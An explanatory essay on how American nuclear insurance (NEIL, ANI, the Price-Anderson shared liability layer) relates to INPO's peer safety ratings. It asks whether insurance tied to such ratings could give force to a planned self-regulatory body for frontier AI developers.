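# Mutual insurance tied to safety ratings: the nuclear precedent and its use for AI

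## Nuclear insurers, the industry's inspection body and the question for AI

Mutual insurance tied to safety ratings is an arrangement in which the firms in a dangerous industry insure one another, and an inspecting body's judgment of each firm's safety affects what the firm pays for cover or whether it can buy cover at all. The American nuclear power industry comes closest to having one. The companies that run the country's reactors own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and share liability for one another's accidents. They also fund and lend staff to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades their plants. The arrangement has recently interested people who think about artificial intelligence, because the largest AI companies are planning an industry body of their own and it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored that body.

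### Mutuals, stock insurers and pools

An ordinary insurance company, called a stock insurer, belongs to shareholders, who keep what is left of the premiums after claims are paid. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders. Suppose twenty bakers set up a company to insure their shops against fire, and each pays in $1,000 a year. In a year without fires, the company can hold the $20,000 in reserve or return it to the bakers. If one bakery burns down in the first year at a cost of $30,000, the company is $10,000 short, and under its rules each baker owes another $500. Insurers call this extra payment a retrospective premium. It is due only after a loss and only up to a fixed maximum. Each baker therefore has much more reason than a stock insurer's customer to care how the other policyholders look after their ovens.

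An insurance pool splits a risk that is too big for one insurer. If a factory wants $500 million of cover and no insurer will cover more than $25 million at a single site, twenty insurers can take $25 million each. A pool's members may be insurance companies or the insured firms themselves, so one cannot tell from the word "pool" who bears the loss.

Insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. A baker whose policy covers all fire damage, for example, has less reason to sweep the chimney. Insurers counter this by inspecting, leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, declining to renew policies, and charging risk-rated premiums, which depend on how risky the insurer judges each customer to be.

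Having no insurance can be worse, because damages that a firm could not pay do not deter it. For example, a haulage firm with $2 million in assets might carry chemicals and have a 1% chance each year of a spill that does $50 million of harm. Better valves would remove that risk for $100,000 a year, well below the expected harm of $500,000 a year. But the firm cannot lose more than its $2 million, so its own expected loss is only $20,000 a year, and it saves money by leaving the valves off. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages it might owe.

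Compulsory insurance can fix this only if premiums reflect risk and the required cover is large enough. If the haulier must carry $50 million of cover and the insurer can tell good valves from bad, the premium will be about $500,000 a year higher with bad valves, so the haulier will buy good ones. If the insurer charges everybody the same, good valves save the haulier nothing, and the policy removes even the $20,000 incentive it had before. If the law requires only $5 million of cover, even a perfectly accurate premium will be just $50,000 higher with bad valves. Good valves would then cost more than they save, even counting the $2 million of its own that the firm could lose.

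### Who insures what at an American reactor

Three arrangements cover an American reactor, and they are easy to run together. Only NEIL is a mutual.

Harm to the public falls under the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957 and requires operators to show that they can pay claims. The first money comes from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurers. ANI's policies provide $500 million for each site, regardless of the number of reactors, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. ANI explains in its history that stock companies created the pool because the country had few plants and each could cause an enormous loss, so many companies had to put up money together. ANI is the only pool that writes this cover, and all other American property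 and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, which is ANI's limit, every licensed operator owes a share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to a ceiling. Together, the shares could total about $15 billion. The arrangement resembles a mutual in that the operators split the loss and pay after the accident. But no company decides whom to admit or what to charge, and the ceiling per reactor is the same however well the plant is run.

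NEIL covers an operator's own losses from an accident: repairs, decontamination, and the output lost while the reactor is idle. NRC rules require at least $1.06 billion of on-site cover at each site, and at present only NEIL sells it. In 2025 AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, reported that NEIL makes distributions to its policyholders and can suspend them when it needs capital. After heavy losses it may also charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, a right it has never used. So that members can pay, NEIL requires them to hold an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral. This requirement addresses the judgment-proof problem within the mutual, where a member could go bankrupt before paying its share of the losses.

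| | What it pays for | Who bears the loss | When the operator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI | Harm to the public, up to $500 million a site | Insurance companies in the pool, and their reinsurers | Every year |
| Shared layer | Harm to the public above ANI's limit | All reactor operators | Only after an accident |
| NEIL | Plant damage, decontamination, lost output | The operators, as owners of the mutual | Every year, and again if losses are very heavy |

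The two insurers are less financially separate than the table suggests. NEIL, the operators' mutual, supplies a good deal of the reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), so it also bears part of the liability risk. ANI in turn runs a pool that reinsures NEIL's property policies.

Still, the division matters to anyone who wants to copy the system, because the main worry about AI is harm to other people. In American nuclear power, a pool of stock insurers and a levy under federal law cover that kind of harm, while the mutual, NEIL, covers the operators' own property and income. A liability mutual for AI developers would therefore differ from NEIL by combining mutual ownership with liability cover. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* does list a European mutual that insures nuclear liability, alongside another for physical damage.

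### Three Mile Island, INPO and NEIL

The division stems partly from the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The liability insurance worked well. Private insurers had $140 million available, adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and the pools had paid about $71 million in all by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The owner was much less well insured. Marsh, an insurance broker that later helped to form NEIL, recalls in *5 lessons from the three mile island nuclear accident* that available cover was $200 million, a small part of the accident's cost, and that many operators had no insurance for lost output.

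The operators had already founded a mutual for plant damage, Nuclear Mutual Limited, in 1973. NEIL followed in 1980 to sell a further layer of property cover and policies against accidental outages, and Nuclear Mutual later merged into it, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*. The NRC began to require on-site cover after the accident because it feared that an owner might be unable to pay for the clean-up.

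INPO came out of a different worry, that one badly run plant could end the whole industry. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives in a speech that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," according to an earlier history quoted in Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012). Utility executives settled on the idea of a common safety body in April and May 1979. On 17 August, they and the industry's research institute met NRC staff to discuss it, according to the attendance list kept by Mattson (1979). Taylor and Wolak give December 1979 as the founding date, but Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* places INPO's incorporation before the president's commission on the accident published its final report at the end of October. Both can be right if INPO was incorporated before its formal launch.

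The leaders of the new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) appeared before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 11 March 1980. The NRC's transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), is the best evidence of what they intended. INPO then had 36 people and a budget of $11 million. It planned to send teams of about six to each plant for a week or two to examine management, training, maintenance and emergency plans. The teams would compare what they found with the best practice in the industry, while the NRC dealt with the legal minimum. In time the inspections produced a peer safety rating, which is a grade that an industry-run body gives to a firm in that industry. INPO's president showed the grades to the assembled chief executives once a year.

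INPO had no legal power to shut a reactor, and still has none, so the commissioners wanted to know what would make a utility listen to it. The answers they got were not quite consistent. William Lee, INPO's chairman, first said that INPO would eventually certify which utilities were eligible for the new insurance against the cost of replacement power. NEIL was not yet selling that insurance. Under the plan, payments would start six months after an accident, at $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for a second year, or about $156 million in all. One utility executive saw the appeal of linking certification to insurance because, as a member of the mutual, he would owe a retrospective premium after somebody else's accident, and he wanted "to be sure that my colleagues are just as good as I am".

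Under questioning, the executives described a looser link between INPO and the insurance. They said the insurer would decide whom to cover and might send its own inspectors. Their lawyers had warned that making INPO membership a condition of insurance raised an antitrust problem, so membership would not be required at first. They had discussed using the insurance to give INPO "clout", but INPO had come first. They also doubted that they needed this leverage much, because a utility that defied INPO would find it harder to borrow. The founders saw the use of an insurance sanction but had not worked out its terms, and they expected other pressures to provide much of the enforcement.

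### A sanction for private AI rules

AI companies are now in a similar position to the utilities in 1979, though they have not had an accident on that scale. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported in September that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight and then turned to a body of their own. All three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The planned body is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* added that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would then lack much of what makes FINRA work, because FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the trade, and federal law requires most of them to belong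 to it. Without legal backing, the new body could write standards, inspect and advise, which is roughly what INPO can do.

Some of those involved think advice will not be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at the end of November that only law could ensure every company complies, and suggested mandatory audits and a government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", a set of fixed costs that large firms can absorb but small ones cannot. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, covers both views. Private rules draw the same suspicion. Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the big laboratories a "cartel".

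Anyone who distrusts state licensing but takes the danger seriously therefore needs someone other than a regulator to penalize firms that break rules or earn bad grades. David Victor, a professor at UC San Diego who sits on INPO's advisory board, recommends INPO as a model for AI in a Los Angeles Times article, *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). He admires INPO for helping firms learn about risks while leaving binding rules and penalties to others. He also thinks that self-regulation in other industries depends on firms' fear that government will step in if they don't act, and he doubts that Washington can still make that threat credible. If he is right about the threat, something else must supply the pressure, and insurance is an obvious candidate. But tying money to the grades could undermine them if he is also right that penalties should be kept separate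 from learning.

INPO's membership shows the limits of goodwill. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Newcomers that have not lived through an accident do not feel that their fate depends on one another's safety, and AI has many newcomers.

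*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats nuclear cover as a case of insurers successfully pricing a rare and enormous loss. But pricing a risk well is not enough to change anyone's conduct. An insurer can give an industry body's grades real force over AI developers only if four conditions all hold. If any one fails, a developer can ignore its grade with little consequence.

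1. **Developers cannot do without the cover.** Reactor operators have no choice, because federal rules require both their liability cover and their on-site cover; the discipline may be private, but public law brings in the customers. A developer that nobody compels could pay its own losses, or risk bankruptcy, and buy nothing.
2. **The rating tracks risk.** A firm with a worse grade must really be likelier to cause a large loss. Otherwise the insurer is charging for paperwork.
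3. **The insurer acts on the rating.** It has to raise the price, cut the cover or refuse it, and the firm has to expect this beforehand. INPO's founders could not promise as much in 1980.
4. **A bad rating costs the firm more than the risky conduct gains it.** The haulier with $5 million of cover faced an accurate premium and still left the valves off. A developer would set the extra premium, and the chance of losing its cover, against whatever it gains by releasing a model before its competitors do.

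## How inspections and ratings enter a nuclear plant's premiums

INPO, ANI and NEIL all send inspectors to American reactors. INPO grades each plant but does not sell insurance. ANI uses its engineers' findings to help set the liability premium. NEIL, the operators' mutual insurer, has its own engineers and can also look at INPO's grades. A bad INPO grade therefore raises an operator's premiums only if ANI or NEIL acts on it, and the evidence that they do is weaker than some accounts suggest.

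### An INPO evaluation

*Lessons Learned* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives one of the fullest public accounts of an INPO visit. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig blew out in 2010, the presidential commission considered whether oil companies should copy the nuclear operators, and it described INPO as it worked at that time.

An inspection team usually had about 20 members. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, and a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other plants for that one inspection and could not work for the utility being inspected. INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, or about 33 sites a year.

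Each inspection took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent in advance, two weeks on site, and a week writing up the findings. Sometimes it took another week to go through them with INPO's president. On site, inspectors watched the operating crew work through exercises on a simulator and, when the timing allowed, watched the plant start up or shut down. They looked at measurable things, such as the workers' total radiation dose and the performance of safety systems, and also judged things that are much harder to measure, such as whether the plant found and fixed its own faults.

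INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking. That is probably good for safety, but it makes the grade a judgment by experienced people. An insurer using the grade would have to trust that judgment, because it could not recalculate the grade itself.

The grades run from 1, the best, to 5.

| INPO grade | Share of grades, about 2010 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
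| 1 | About 40% | INPO congratulated the plant in front of the whole industry conference |
| 2 | 40 to 50% | Only the chief executives heard the grade |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15% | The chief executive of a plant graded 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | A shutdown |

Once a year, the president of INPO privately read out every site's grade to the chief executives of the 26 utilities that then ran reactors. Site managers also learned their results, but the public did not. INPO met the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and told it about serious problems at particular plants. A grade of 5 is followed by a shutdown, which the operator or the NRC must order because INPO cannot.

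Between 80% and 90% of grades were a 1 or a 2, so an insurer that priced by INPO grade alone would have put most plants into just two classes. If the shares held across all 66 sites, only seven to ten sites had a 3 or a 4 at any given time. The grades can identify the few plants in trouble, but they are much less useful for telling the fifth-safest plant from the twenty-fifth. A premium based on them alone would also give a plant already graded 1 no reason to improve further.

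### ANI's engineers and the liability premium

According to *Engineering for Safety*, by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), ANI's engineers visit plants to protect the pool's member insurers and their reinsurers, and to gather information for underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to insure) and rating (here, setting the price). They cover subjects relevant to an insurer of harm to other people, including the protection of workers from radiation and the plant's releases into the environment. A worn turbine that could deprive the owner of months of output would matter much more to NEIL.

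Nuclear insurers have shared inspections from the beginning. *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an actuarial paper by Butler from about 1959, describes two pools, one formed by stock insurers and the other by mutual insurers, that inspected plants jointly and charged identical rates. The pools had very few staff, so employees of the member companies did the field work at the pools' expense. An insurer with a small share of a reactor's risk could hardly have afforded to send its own nuclear engineers, so it relied on the common inspection and price.

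The findings affect today's premium through each site's Engineering Rating Factor, which is based on ANI's inspections. A factor 10% above the norm raises a plant's liability premium by 10%, so the premium is risk-rated. However, *Engineering for Safety* doesn't give the factor's range, which determines how much it can change a premium.

ANI describes its inspections as independent of those by INPO and the NRC, but it keeps in touch with both to avoid duplicating work. An ANI engineer might therefore hear that INPO is worried about a plant and inspect it more closely. INPO's concern would then influence the premium, but much less directly than a rule that adds a set percentage for a grade of 3.

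Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, compares liability and property premiums with key measures of nuclear safety and presents the result as evidence that insurance and safety are related. One would hope to find such a relationship if the rating tracks risk, the second of the four conditions, but the result is easy to overinterpret.

If plants with a low Engineering Rating Factor also had few NRC violations and did well on INPO's performance measures, that correlation wouldn't show whether INPO's grades affect premiums. ANI might have copied INPO, or its own engineers might equally have inspected the same plants and found the same problems, such as leaking valves. In the second case, premiums would track risk but INPO's grades would have no effect on them, and an industry body that hoped to use premiums to enforce its own standards couldn't do so. It would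 help to follow plants whose INPO grade fell between two ANI inspections and see whether the factor rose before ANI's engineers returned. INPO's secrecy makes that study difficult for an outsider.

The correlation also can't show that premiums made anybody more careful. If ANI charges dangerous plants more and they carry on as before, premiums and safety will still be correlated. The oil spill commission found that automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer over INPO's first 30 years. Anything else that moved steadily over those decades, including premiums, would correlate with the improvement whether or not it contributed. Gudgel's earlier dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), cautiously concludes that insurance "can improve the safety posture" of firms that work with emerging technologies. That seems right, but it leaves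 open how often insurance does so and by how much.

ANI's premiums have also included an older incentive, a refund plan. The insurers set aside part of each premium as a reserve for losses, and later return money from it if the whole industry's losses stay low. This rewards safety collectively, so each operator keeps little of what its own care saves. Suppose 66 sites pay equal premiums, and one operator prevents a $6.6 million claim by spending money on training. The reserve is $6.6 million larger, but that operator's share of the extra money is only $100,000. The other $6.5 million goes to the other operators. The refund gives operators some reason to want a body like INPO, since they all gain if the worst plant improves, but it gives the worst plant's own operator very little reason to improve it.

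### NEIL and INPO's grades

According to *Lessons Learned*, INPO's grades directly affect the premiums NEIL charges, and sites with top grades pay less than sites with lower ones. NEIL may visit INPO's office at least once a year to look at the grades, but it gets no copies. The commission concluded that utilities have "a tremendous financial incentive" to carry out INPO's recommendations. It gave no figure for the discount, and it is a secondary source on nuclear insurance because it was investigating an oil spill.

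The insurance policies are better evidence of what operators have agreed to. *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Hyde, 2007), a submission to the NRC, contains the text of NEIL's policies for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, for the year from October 2006. The first policy provided $500 million of cover for a premium of $1,963,000, and two of its clauses tie the cover to INPO.

The first is a surcharge, the only explicit one. If INPO puts the plant in "Category Number Five", the operator must tell NEIL within seven days and pay an additional premium within 20 business days of NEIL's demand. If the operator fails to do this, NEIL need not honour the policy. By 2006 at the latest, then, a bad INPO grade could raise a premium under the contract. But the clause sets no amount, and it applies only to the lowest grade, which no plant had received since the late 1980s. A plant that slid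 from a 1 to a 4 would have owed nothing extra under it.

NEIL could still have rewarded good grades when it set the basic premium each year. The policy shows only the total, so the $1,963,000 might reflect a discount for a grade of 1. The commission may well be right that top-rated sites pay less. The policy does not contradict it, but does not show the size of any discount, which would matter to anyone hoping to copy the arrangement.

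The second clause ends the policy automatically if INPO suspends or cancels the operator's membership and the operator fails to tell NEIL within five business days. An operator that lost its membership but reported it in time would keep its policy, at least for the moment. The commission described the rule as requiring an operator that leaves INPO to notify NEIL and show how it will get equivalent oversight. No operator had ever left, and the commission thought that if one did, NEIL's board would soon discuss withdrawing the operator's cover.

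I would put more weight on this clause than on the surcharge.

 

An operator cannot do without NEIL's cover, so it has strong reasons to stay in INPO and let the inspectors in. The membership rule gets every plant inspected, but it doesn't specify what happens after a bad inspection, since a plant graded 4 is as much a member as one graded 1.

Besides relying on INPO, NEIL can learn about a plant from its own panel of employed and contract nuclear engineers, which AM Best notes is there to prevent losses. Under the South Texas policy, these engineers could inspect the plant at any reasonable time. If they found a dangerous condition in a machine, NEIL could ask the operator to take the machine out of service. NEIL could also ask for prompt correction if the staff's qualifications, or the way they ran and maintained the plant, fell short of its own standards. If the operator refused, it could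 lose cover for any resulting damage. These requests are more specific than a grade on a five-point scale because they identify a defect and a remedy.

Comparing one plant's premiums over time doesn't reveal much about the grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) charged South Texas $1,323,600, and the plant's premium rose by 48% over the next five years. Its maximum retrospective premium rose faster, from $6.6 million to $19.6 million, because NEIL also raised the limit from five times the annual premium to ten. The higher multiple applies to a member regardless of its safety record. The higher annual premium might reflect a worse grade, more expensive reinsurance, or a general increase for all members, but the two policies don't show which.

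NEIL also gives premium credits that do not depend on a plant's safety rating, to members that accept a larger deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself). Its board revised these credits in December 2017 to encourage members to keep more of their own risk, according to Aon's *U.S. Power Industry Update* (2018). South Texas had a deductible of $2.5 million for each reactor in 2006. An operator that raised its deductible to $10 million would pay the first $10 million of any damage, which would give it more reason to prevent small and medium-sized accidents. A larger deductible therefore reduces moral hazard, but it does little about very large accidents, where even $10 million is a small part of the loss.

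### Setting a price with no accidents to count

Unlike car insurers, nuclear insurers had no accident record to draw on when they started, as Butler openly acknowledged. The larger of the two pools had paid no claims. For the odds of a serious accident at a large reactor, Butler used a 1957 government study, in which the experts willing to give a number put the odds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion a year. Estimates of the property damage from such an accident ranged from $500,000 to $7 billion.

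The pools offered $60 million of cover. At the experts' odds, the expected cost of a loss that used up the whole policy was between six cents a year (at 1 in a billion) and $600 a year (at 1 in 100,000). Yet Butler thought that the larger pool's premiums might reach about $2 million in 1960, once some big reactors had started up. Smaller accidents and running costs explain part of the difference. But the insurers were plainly charging for committing a great deal of money to a risk that nobody understood, rather than multiplying the experts' odds by the size of the policy.

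Later experience could correct the price, but only slowly. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, another early actuarial paper, gives a formula for adjusting rates:

rate modification = (Aₙ + Z × Aₑ + (1 − Z) × Eₑ) / Eₜ

Each symbol except Z is a loss ratio, meaning losses as a share of premiums. Aₙ is the actual ratio for normal losses, and Aₑ is the actual ratio for excess losses, which are rare and very large. Eₑ is the expected ratio for excess losses, and Eₜ is the expected ratio for all losses together. Z, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight the insurer gives to its own experience of excess losses. The paper gave full weight to 10 years of experience for normal losses and limited weight to 20 years of experience for excess losses.

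To take invented figures, suppose the insurer expected losses of 60% of premiums, of which 20 points were for very large accidents, but normal losses came to 30% and there were no large accidents. If Z is 0.1, the top of the formula is 0.30 + 0 + 0.18, or 0.48. Dividing by 0.60 gives 0.80, so rates fall by 20%. Most of that reduction comes from normal losses, since rates would still have fallen by about 17% if the insurer had ignored its clean record on large accidents. Giving that record little weight is sensible, because ten years without a large accident are weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a thousand years. As a result, premiums respond more slowly to the accidents that most worry outsiders than to minor fires and broken machinery.

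One can also run the calculation backwards and infer the odds from the price. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, did this for the NRC. They were studying whether utilities could insure one another against having to dismantle a reactor early, and needed to know how often accidents would force them to. They estimated the probability in three ways: from the industry's accident record, from the premiums of existing insurance programmes, and from the government's Reactor Safety Study. The logic of the second method is simple. If an insurer has $1 million a year left after expenses for each reactor, and would pay out $400 million after a serious accident, it breaks even with one such accident in every 400 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

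The premium-based estimate is usually given as about 1 in 400 reactor-years, whereas the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000. People who favour regulation through insurance can point to this gap, because the insurers, who had their own money at stake, seem far less complacent than the government's experts.

Several things weaken the comparison. Chernick and colleagues used premiums from 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident, while the official study came out four years before it, so only the insurers could take the accident into account. Insurers also charge extra for bearing uncertainty, so their premiums imply higher odds than they believe. And an accident that exhausts a property policy is a different event from a core melt.

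The later record does not support the insurers' estimate either. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981. At a risk of 1 in 400 per reactor-year, one would expect at least ten serious accidents in that time, but there has been none on the scale of Three Mile Island. Reactors may have become safer, which was INPO's purpose. The official estimate of 1 in 20,000 is also hard to reconcile with the record, because Three Mile Island came after only about 500 reactor-years of American operation. At that rate, the chance of a meltdown so early was about 1 in 40. The true risk may have been between the two estimates.

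To discipline operators, getting the differences between plants right matters more than getting the average right. An insurer could overestimate the danger of every reactor tenfold and still rank them correctly, so that the most dangerous plant would pay the most. The 1981 exercise tested only the average. The evidence suggests that ANI relied on engineers' judgment for the ranking. *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*, a paper given at a 1992 conference, 35 years after the pools began, described ANI's assessment as mainly qualitative and its exposure as unsuited to actuarial methods.

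New reactor designs raise the problem again, since they have no operating record. Kate Fowler, who leads the nuclear business at the insurance broker WTW, argues in *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026) that the insurer's engineering review "quietly determines whether projects move forward". A broker has an interest in making that review sound important, but it is plausible that the review comes first and loss data come decades later, if at all. An insurer of frontier AI would also have to start with an engineering review, before it had loss data.

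### What a surcharge costs an operator

The average liability premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If inspectors correctly identified problems at such a site and the insurer responded with a 20% surcharge, a figure assumed here for illustration, the operator would pay about $220,000 more a year.

A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full power earns $40,000 an hour if electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, so the surcharge equals about five and a half hours of output. If the reactor runs for 90% of the year's 8,760 hours, the surcharge adds less than three cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Costs in Context* (2025) puts the average generation cost for operators with a single plant at $32.22 per megawatt-hour, so the increase is less than a tenth of one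 percent.

A surcharge on NEIL's premium would also be small compared with the value of the plant's output. A 20% surcharge on the first South Texas policy would have been $392,600, or about five hours of output if the plant is treated as two 1,000-megawatt reactors at the same electricity price. The operator bought two further layers of NEIL cover, so a surcharge on all of it would have been larger, but it would have to be many times larger to be a significant share of the plant's revenue.

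Suppose the plant has a fault that can be fixed only by shutting the reactor down for a day. The lost output costs $960,000, not counting parts. If the operator considered only its liability premium, the repair would take more than four years of avoided surcharges to pay for itself. The operator might also pass the surcharge on to its customers, since many utilities recover their costs through regulated electricity prices and a regulator may allow them to include premiums. Chernick and colleagues discuss in an appendix whether the premiums for their proposed pool could be included in those prices.

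## Shared liability after an accident under the Price-Anderson Act

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a serious accident at another company's plant could cost an operator up to $166 million for each reactor it owns, far more than a surcharge on its own premium. The Act therefore gives operators a financial stake in how the others run their plants, but it doesn't charge them according to how safe their own plants are.

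### Who pays, and in what order

Private insurance pays first, through the $500 million policy for each site. The Act sets that amount indirectly, by requiring the operator of any reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts to carry as much liability cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) describes the limit as a lifetime one, so old claims at a site count against it.

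The owners of all the reactors pay next, through a retrospective premium. Current federal rules, as published on eCFR, cap this at $158.026 million per reactor for one accident and $24.714 million in any one year. In July 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted 95 reactors in the arrangement, of which 94 were operating and one, Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, no longer runs but still takes part. The maximum for all 95 is about $15 billion. If claims and legal costs exceed that, owners owe up to 5% more per reactor, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million each and about $15.8 billion in total.

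The third part of the Act limits liability to the private cover plus the shared layer, or about $16.3 billion. Nobody, including suppliers, has to pay damages above that limit. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC, explains that if a badly made valve causes an accident, the operators' cover protects the valve's maker too.

The table shows how the bill for one accident would be split at today's amounts. The largest figure, $56.8 billion, is the highest estimate of off-site costs that Arceneaux and colleagues found in operators' risk assessments. The lowest was $6.05 billion.

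| Damage to the public | ANI pays | Each of the 95 reactors owes | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million (Three Mile Island) | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47.4 million | Nothing |
| $16.3 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | Nothing |
| $56.8 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $40.5 billion |

No American accident has yet triggered the Act's retrospective premiums, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so nobody has seen how reactor owners would behave if they had to pay them.

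The money would also arrive slowly. An owner paying $24.7 million a year would need more than six years to pay the maximum for one reactor, and the owners of all 95 reactors would pay about $2.3 billion a year. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the rest, and later premiums would repay the Treasury with interest. If a court finds that damages may exceed the limit, insurers and owners can pay out only 15% of the limit, about $2.4 billion, until the court approves more. This stops the first claimants from using up the fund before people with injuries that appear later, such as cancers, have come forward.

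Owners can't easily avoid paying. Each year they must show the NRC that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit, a bond or accounts showing enough cash. If an owner still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim over all its property. If the owner can afford to repay the NRC but doesn't do so within 120 days of being told to, it faces a 30-day suspension of its licence, after which the NRC can end the licence. A private mutual could also require letters of credit, but it couldn't suspend or end a licence.

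Within 90 days of a court's finding that damages may exceed the limit, the president must send Congress an estimate of the excess, proposals for raising the money and at least one plan for compensating every valid claim in full. Congress promises to then take "whatever action is determined to be necessary", according to the statute's text in OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*. The promise doesn't specify an amount or a source of money, and a plan is approved only if the Senate passes a resolution for it within 60 days of session. Congress could use general taxation or put a new tax on the reactor operators, which the Act expressly allows. The limit therefore protects owners a little less than it appears to, though such a tax could again fall on careful and careless owners alike.

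For an accident like the one at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, where three reactors released radiation, the Congressional Research Service calculates a liability limit of $47.8 billion by counting the shared layer three times. But the statute sets the maximum per incident, so the calculation seems to require three incidents rather than one, and each reactor's owner would then owe nearly $500 million. Even $47.8 billion would be far less than the cost of Fukushima, which Arceneaux and colleagues put at more than $200 billion.

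### The same maximum for every reactor

Under the 1957 Act, operators bought $60 million of private cover and the federal government promised up to $500 million more. Operators did not share liability for each other's accidents. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share by making operators liable for up to $5 million per reactor if an accident at any plant exceeded the private cover. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, these contributions reached $400 million. Together with the $160 million of private cover then available, they matched the original total of $560 million, and the federal guarantee for large reactors ended.

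Congress raised the maximum to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and to $95.8 million in 2005, and inflation adjustments have since brought it to today's figure. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the $63 million as a compromise between paying victims more and limiting the burden on the industry. It wasn't an estimate of the danger a reactor posed.

The 1975 law let the NRC set a lower premium for some reactors based on "size, location, and other factors pertaining to the hazard", but Congress removed that provision in 1988, according to the amendment notes on OpenJurist. The provision was mostly about the reactor rather than the people running it, although "other factors" might have included an owner's safety record. Since 1988 the NRC has been able to reduce a year's payment only if a second accident happens in the same year, or if the full amount would cause undue hardship to a company with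 several reactors or to its customers. The owner must pay the difference later, with interest, and can't get a discount for operating safely.

Several small reactors at the same site count as one if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would therefore owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million.

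Reactors below 100 megawatts stay out of the shared layer entirely. Their required private cover comes from a formula:

cover = $185 × thermal power in kilowatts × population factor

The population factor ranges from 1 to 2, depending on how many people live nearby and how close they are. A reactor with 250 thermal megawatts in an empty area would need about $46 million of cover. Near a city the formula would double that, but the rules cap it at $74 million. The federal government still backs these reactors up to $560 million. The formula comes closer than anything else in the Act to adjusting for risk, but it doesn't include how well the operator runs the plant.

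The R Street Institute's *R Sheet On Price-Anderson* argues that insurance law should take account of newer reactor designs, some of which may be unable to melt down. This would be sensible if the designs are as safe as claimed. But only a discount for maintaining a reactor properly, rather than for buying a safer model, could enforce the judgments of an inspecting body such as INPO.

### What sharing does to an owner's incentives

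Let N be the number of reactors in the arrangement, k the number that one owner has, and L the damage above the $500 million of private cover. Until the maximum is reached, the owner pays:

owner's payment = (k / N) × L

An owner's share of L depends on how many reactors it owns, regardless of whose reactor had the accident. With 95 reactors in total, an owner of one pays about 1.05% of L, and an owner of 20 pays about 21%.

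In the table's $5 billion accident, L is $4.5 billion. An owner with one reactor would lose all of that if it had to pay alone. Under the Act, it pays $47.4 million and the other owners pay the remaining $4.45 billion.

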